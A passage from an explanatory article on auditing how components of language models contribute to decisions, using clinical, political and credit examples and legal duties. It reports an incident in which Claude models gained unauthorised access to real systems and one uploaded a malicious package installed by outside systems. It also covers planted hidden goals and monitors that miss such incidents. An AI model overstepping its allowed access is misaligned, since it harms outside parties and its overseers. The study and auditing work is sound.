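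Arora and colleagues found the same dependence on the direction of the intervention. They normally train their method by replacing low-ranked components and rewarding the original answer, which matches the benchmark. When they instead trained it to replace high-ranked components and produce the contrasting answer, it scored worse on the benchmark but better on a test in that direction. Switching both training and testing to zero ablation also changed the ranking of the other methods. AttnLRP then did much better than a version of integrated gradients that had previously been a strong competitor.

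The tests are still informative. The hidden prompts for the name task contain names and objects that don't appear in the public data, so a method can't succeed by memorising examples. Using the same intervention as the benchmark doesn't guarantee a good score either. Restoring one component at a time uses the same contrasting prompts but did no better than a random order.

Agreement between methods is less likely to be circular when they define contribution differently. Jantsch and colleagues scored all 1,024 heads in Llama on the name task, once with layer-wise target propagation, which uses no ablation, and once with exact activation patching. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The full rankings had a correlation of only 0.39, mostly because about 900 heads had almost no effect, so their order was close to random.

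## What an audit can claim from each definition

An auditor has to turn contribution scores into claims that a developer, a court or a patient might act on. Each definition of contribution supports a different kind of claim, so it helps to decide which question the audit should answer before computing any scores.

| Question | Definition to use | A sentence the evidence supports | A sentence it doesn't support |
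|---|---|---|---|
| Which components are worth testing? | Gradients | "These 50 components had the largest estimated effects, so we tested them by removal." | "The components we didn't test had no effect." |
| Did the decision need this component? | Ablation, alone and in groups | "With both heads set to zero, the model chose the other answer." | "Removing one head changed nothing, so the model didn't use it." |
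| How did its influence reach the output? | Direct effects, holding later components fixed | "Most of this head's effect passed through later layers." | "This head had no direct effect, so it played no part." |
| How should we divide the credit? | Shapley values, with the game stated | "With these three players and zero as the reference, this head's share is 2.5 of 5 units." | "Removing this head would lower the margin by 2.5." |
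| What makes decisions differ across many cases? | Variance shares | "This head accounts for 30 percent of the variance in the margin across these 10,000 applications." | "This head was 30 percent of the reason for this applicant's refusal." |

The ablation sentence about one head fails because a backup may have taken over when the auditor removed it.

### Gradient scores in a clinical model

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, combine gradients with removal. Their model predicts from intensive care discharge notes whether the patient will die within 30 days. Such models can learn shortcuts from headings, separators and standard phrases, which reflect how a hospital writes its notes rather than how ill the patient is.

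To find these shortcuts, Mu and Chen trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activity as a small number of active features. One version has 8,192 features, of which 64 are active on each token. A language model then labelled each feature as clinically relevant or as an artefact of the writing. A feature's contribution to one prediction is:

score = Σₜ (activation at token t) × (gradient at token t · the feature's vector)

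This is attribution patching with zero as the reference. Scoring every feature on the whole test set took about six minutes on one graphics processor.

Mu and Chen compared the scores with the effects of exact removal on 30 notes held back from training. The rankings had a correlation of 0.976 and the sizes 0.935. Attribution patching had done far worse on whole MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, probably because replacing a layer's output is a much bigger change than removing one feature.

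This is good evidence for using gradients to rank single features in this model. It is weaker evidence about the predictions that matter most, those for patients who died within 30 days. Fewer than 4 percent of the notes in the dataset belong to these patients, so 30 notes chosen at random would include about one. An auditor should also check whether the correlations include inactive features, which would inflate the agreement because they score exactly zero under both methods. The comparison removes one feature at a time, so it doesn't cover features that can compensate for each other's removal.

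Mu and Chen also subtract every artefact feature while they train the later layers. They leave the rest of the layer's activity alone to preserve clinical information that the autoencoder fails to capture, but this also preserves any formatting information it fails to capture. A hospital could say that it had subtracted these particular features, but not that the model can no longer use a note's format.

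### One finding from screening to claim

In an invented example, a hospital's model of this kind rates a patient as likely to die, with the logit for death 3.5 higher than the logit for survival. An auditor suspects that the note's format influenced the rating.

The auditor first scores all 8,192 features by gradient and removes the top 50 one at a time. A feature for kidney failure scores 1.0, and a feature that responds to one clinic's discharge template scores 0.9. Removing the template feature lowers the margin by 2, more than twice the gradient estimate, but the model still predicts death. The auditor can say that the template feature supported the prediction, but not that it determined the outcome.

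The next step is to look for backups. With the template feature removed, the auditor scores the features again. One that responds to the dividing lines between sections rises from 0.1, which had left it outside the top 50, to 1.8. The auditor then runs every combination of the three features:

| Features set to zero | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5 |
| Template | 1.5 |
| Dividers | 2.5 |
| Kidney failure | 2.5 |
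| Template and dividers | −0.5 |
| Template and kidney failure | 0.5 |
| Dividers and kidney failure | 1.5 |
| All three | −1.5 |

Only one pair of features reverses the prediction when removed with the third left in place. Removing the dividers lowers the margin by 1 when the template feature is present and by 2 when it is absent, so the two are partly redundant.

To find the effect's route, the auditor removes the pair again while holding every later component at its original output. The margin falls by 0.5 instead of 4, so most of the effect depends on later components. When the auditor lets only one head in layer 10 respond, the margin falls by 3. The auditor can then claim that most of the effect can travel through this head, although other heads might be able to carry it too.

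If the hospital wants shares, it can use the Shapley values, which are 2.5 for the template, 1.5 for the dividers and 1 for kidney failure. They add up to 5, the difference between the original margin of 3.5 and the margin of −1.5 with all three features at zero. The template's share is therefore 2.5 out of 5, or 50 percent. Dividing 2.5 by the original margin would wrongly give 71 percent.

Two more checks test whether removal simply damaged the model. The auditor removes 100 random pairs of features with similar activation, and the largest fall in the margin is 0.4. The auditor also rewrites the note as plain paragraphs with the same clinical facts, which gives a margin of −0.2. Because the rewritten note is an ordinary input, this second result doesn't depend on putting the network into an artificial state.

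The finding so far concerns one patient. Among 60 other patients whose notes used the template and whom the model rated as likely to die, removing the pair reverses 30 predictions. That is 50 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 38 to 62 percent. The auditor can now write:

> For this note, setting both the template and divider features to zero reversed the prediction, but setting either one alone to zero did not. Setting both to zero also reversed about half of the high-risk predictions in a sample of notes that used this template.

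This doesn't establish that the original prediction was wrong, which depends on what happened to the patient, or that the template matters much across the hospital. If the pair adds 4 units to the margin in 2 percent of notes, independently of everything else, it causes a variance of 16 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.31, which is only 5 percent of a total variance of 6. An auditor who looked only at variance shares could overlook a feature that decides half of the cases in which it appears.

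### What a feature's name and activity can support

The example assumes that the template feature really responds to templates. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, treat every automatic feature name as a hypothesis to be checked with new examples, altered prompts and interventions. They don't accept activity on a prompt as enough evidence that a feature matters. The feature must also be strongly represented in the audited model, follow the behaviour across the test prompts, or change the behaviour when someone intervenes on it.

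The atlas is a set of features learned jointly from several previously studied models. To audit a new model, auditors fit a linear map from the atlas's features to the new model's activity, then train a second set of features on the activity that the atlas does not reproduce. They can therefore reuse the names and checks from earlier models and concentrate on what is new.

Wu and Che tested this by training three hidden goals, such as promoting an invented dessert brand, into each of two models, Mistral and Qwen. In six runs, three per model with different random seeds, the planted goal was the top-ranked feature in the second set. Intervening on the model's activity reduced the planted behaviour to zero for every combination of goal and model. In matched controls, the behaviour's rate started at zero and stayed there, which shows that the intervention didn't introduce the behaviour but reveals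 little about other side effects.

They also found features in the unmodified Qwen model for text about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting public order before individual rights. Strengthening or weakening these features steadily changed how often the model refused political prompts and how often it framed them in terms of law and order. Its answers to 100 unrelated prompts didn't change.

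Wu and Che limit the claim to a comparison with the four models in that atlas, on the prompts they used. They need this limit because the atlas fits Qwen poorly. Replacing Qwen's activity with the atlas's reconstruction raised Qwen's prediction loss by 1.04, compared with 0.10 or less for the four reference models. Some of what the atlas misses may therefore be ordinary activity that it reconstructs badly. An auditor could claim that Qwen has politically relevant features these four models don't account for, but not that the features are unique to Qwen or that its developer put them there.

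Interventions can also support a claim about the pathway through which a component affected a decision. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied 129 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When a sentence before the question suggested that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. They traced the drop to harm-detection features and a refusal feature, which reduced how much certain attention heads attended to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone restored accuracy to 93 percent. An attribution graph with frozen attention weights would have left out this pathway.

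The result, which Goel and colleagues present as preliminary, supports the claim that suppressing this feature undoes most of the drop, since accuracy recovered 44.9 of the 51.9 lost points. It does not show that the feature accounts for 87 percent of the drop, because suppressing a different feature might recover just as much, and the two percentages would then add up to more than 100.

### How a laboratory investigates an incident

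In September 2026, Anthropic published an investigation of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

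In July, Anthropic reported that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now concedes that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote.

Anthropic lists four methods its researchers used: reading the models' reasoning, interrupting the models with questions, translating their internal activity into words, and editing transcripts before letting the models continue. None of these methods produces a contribution score for a component. Editing a transcript follows the same logic as ablation, except that the researchers change a piece of evidence instead of a component.

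They made these edits just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of continuations that acknowledged this possibility from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share that took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. The model's stated belief was therefore a poor guide to what drove the action.

An explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped every attempt at the original upload. But in 22 percent of continuations, the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. As with backup heads, measuring only the original route would have missed this change in behavior.

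Controls made a large difference to some results. A second model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. When the researchers reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. Adding a statement to its reasoning that the situation was real raised this to 100 percent, but adding neutral text also raised it, to 14 percent. That 14 percent is the better baseline for judging the statement's effect, because inserting any text may change what a model does.

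The researchers also looked for signs of doubt in Mythos 5's internal activity. In sentences that called the environment simulated, representations of words such as "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6 percent of positions, compared with 8.2 percent in a matched control. Without the control, an auditor might have treated the whole 11.6 percent as hidden doubt. Text translations of the model's activity also contained signs that it was rationalising, but Anthropic notes that these translations may just describe an argument the model was openly writing. It concludes only that the internal evidence "weakly" suggests a mismatch between what the model wrote and what it represented.

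Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, because a language model graded most of the outputs and any bias in its grading should affect both conditions similarly. Auditors who use automatic graders should also report their results as comparisons between conditions.

The search for a root cause in training was less conclusive, and Anthropic reports that it found no single one. The researchers found biased reasoning in training transcripts, but it didn't become more common as training went on. Adding more alignment training reduced it on a separate test. This is evidence that more alignment training can help, but not that too little of it caused the incident.

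In December 2026, Lindsey described root-cause investigations of this kind as a growing need and a focus of Anthropic's interpretability team. Some of the company's monitors now rely on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

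Monitors that read only written reasoning can also miss problems. Anthropic found that one set would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. An alarm from either kind of monitor is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

### What the law asks of an explanation

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. The instructions for use must describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

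Article 86 gives individuals the right to ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on most types of high-risk system listed in the Act, including those used for credit and hiring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

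Neither article prescribes a definition of contribution. A list of attention heads would hardly satisfy Article 86, because the person would learn nothing from it about their case or how staff used the model's output. An organisation could still use component scores to help check that its explanation matches what the model used.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both articles. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, including Article 13, to as late as December 2027 for many systems. An auditor should therefore confirm which dates apply to the system before citing either article as a current duty.

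The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender can't just state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The statute itself imposes the duty to give reasons, so the duty doesn't depend on agency guidance and applies however complex the model is.

The official commentary on Regulation B even discusses reference values, though not by that name. For scoring systems, it suggests finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. It accepts other methods that give similar results. But its two suggestions can themselves disagree:

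| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 25 | 15 | 24 | 14 |

In this invented case, the leading reason is credit history under the first method and income under the second. Both results are valid because the methods measure different things. The first method is more useful to someone who wants to know what would have got them approved.

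Correlated factors make the reasons less stable. Caraker and colleagues describe a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio. Across 20 retrained versions, income could be the main factor by Shapley value about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. Of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, 68 percent had rankings that were unstable in this way. They argue that Article 13 requires providers to disclose this instability as a foreseeable circumstance.

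That argument is reasonable, but the instability doesn't make a notice about one applicant false. The notice has to give the reasons for the decision made with the model the lender used, and those reasons don't depend on versions it never used. The lender could say that income was the main factor in this decision under a stated method, but not that income would have been the main factor with any equally accurate model.

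### What a report should disclose

In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) argues that strong audits state the scope of their questions, the thresholds they use and the limits of their data. Clear methods also make the findings harder for the audited organisation to dispute. For contribution scores, a reader needs at least the eight items below, which the table lists for the discharge template.

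| Item | Entry for the template finding |
|---|---|
| Component set | 8,192 learned features at one layer, and how much of the layer's activity they fail to reproduce |
| Margin | Logit for death minus logit for survival, with the change in each logit listed separately |
| Reference | Zero for each feature, repeated with a rewritten note |
| Ordering rule | Equal weight for all six orders of the three features |
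| Joint ablations | All eight combinations, and how many features the search for backups covered |
| Sampling error | 30 of 60 predictions reversed, with an interval of 38 to 62 percent; none for the Shapley values, which are exact |
| Random-model control | The largest effect that the same search finds in copies of the network with random weights |
| Agreement across definitions | Gradients, removal and Shapley values all give the template a positive score, but gradients rank kidney failure above it |

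An audit should report disagreements between methods because they are informative. Here, the low gradient scores for the template and the dividers were a clue that the two features overlap. Agreement is most convincing when the methods could have failed in different ways. For instance, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked what their translations of Claude's activity suggested by varying the prompts and using other interpretability tools.

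Contribution scores can also be made to mislead, so an auditor should be able to rerun the analysis instead of relying on the developer's scores. This requires access to the model's internal activity. Diakopoulos notes that the right level of access depends on the question and has to be balanced against security, privacy and intellectual property. An auditor who can only send text to the hospital's model and read its predictions can't set a feature to zero, and could run only the example's test with the rewritten note.
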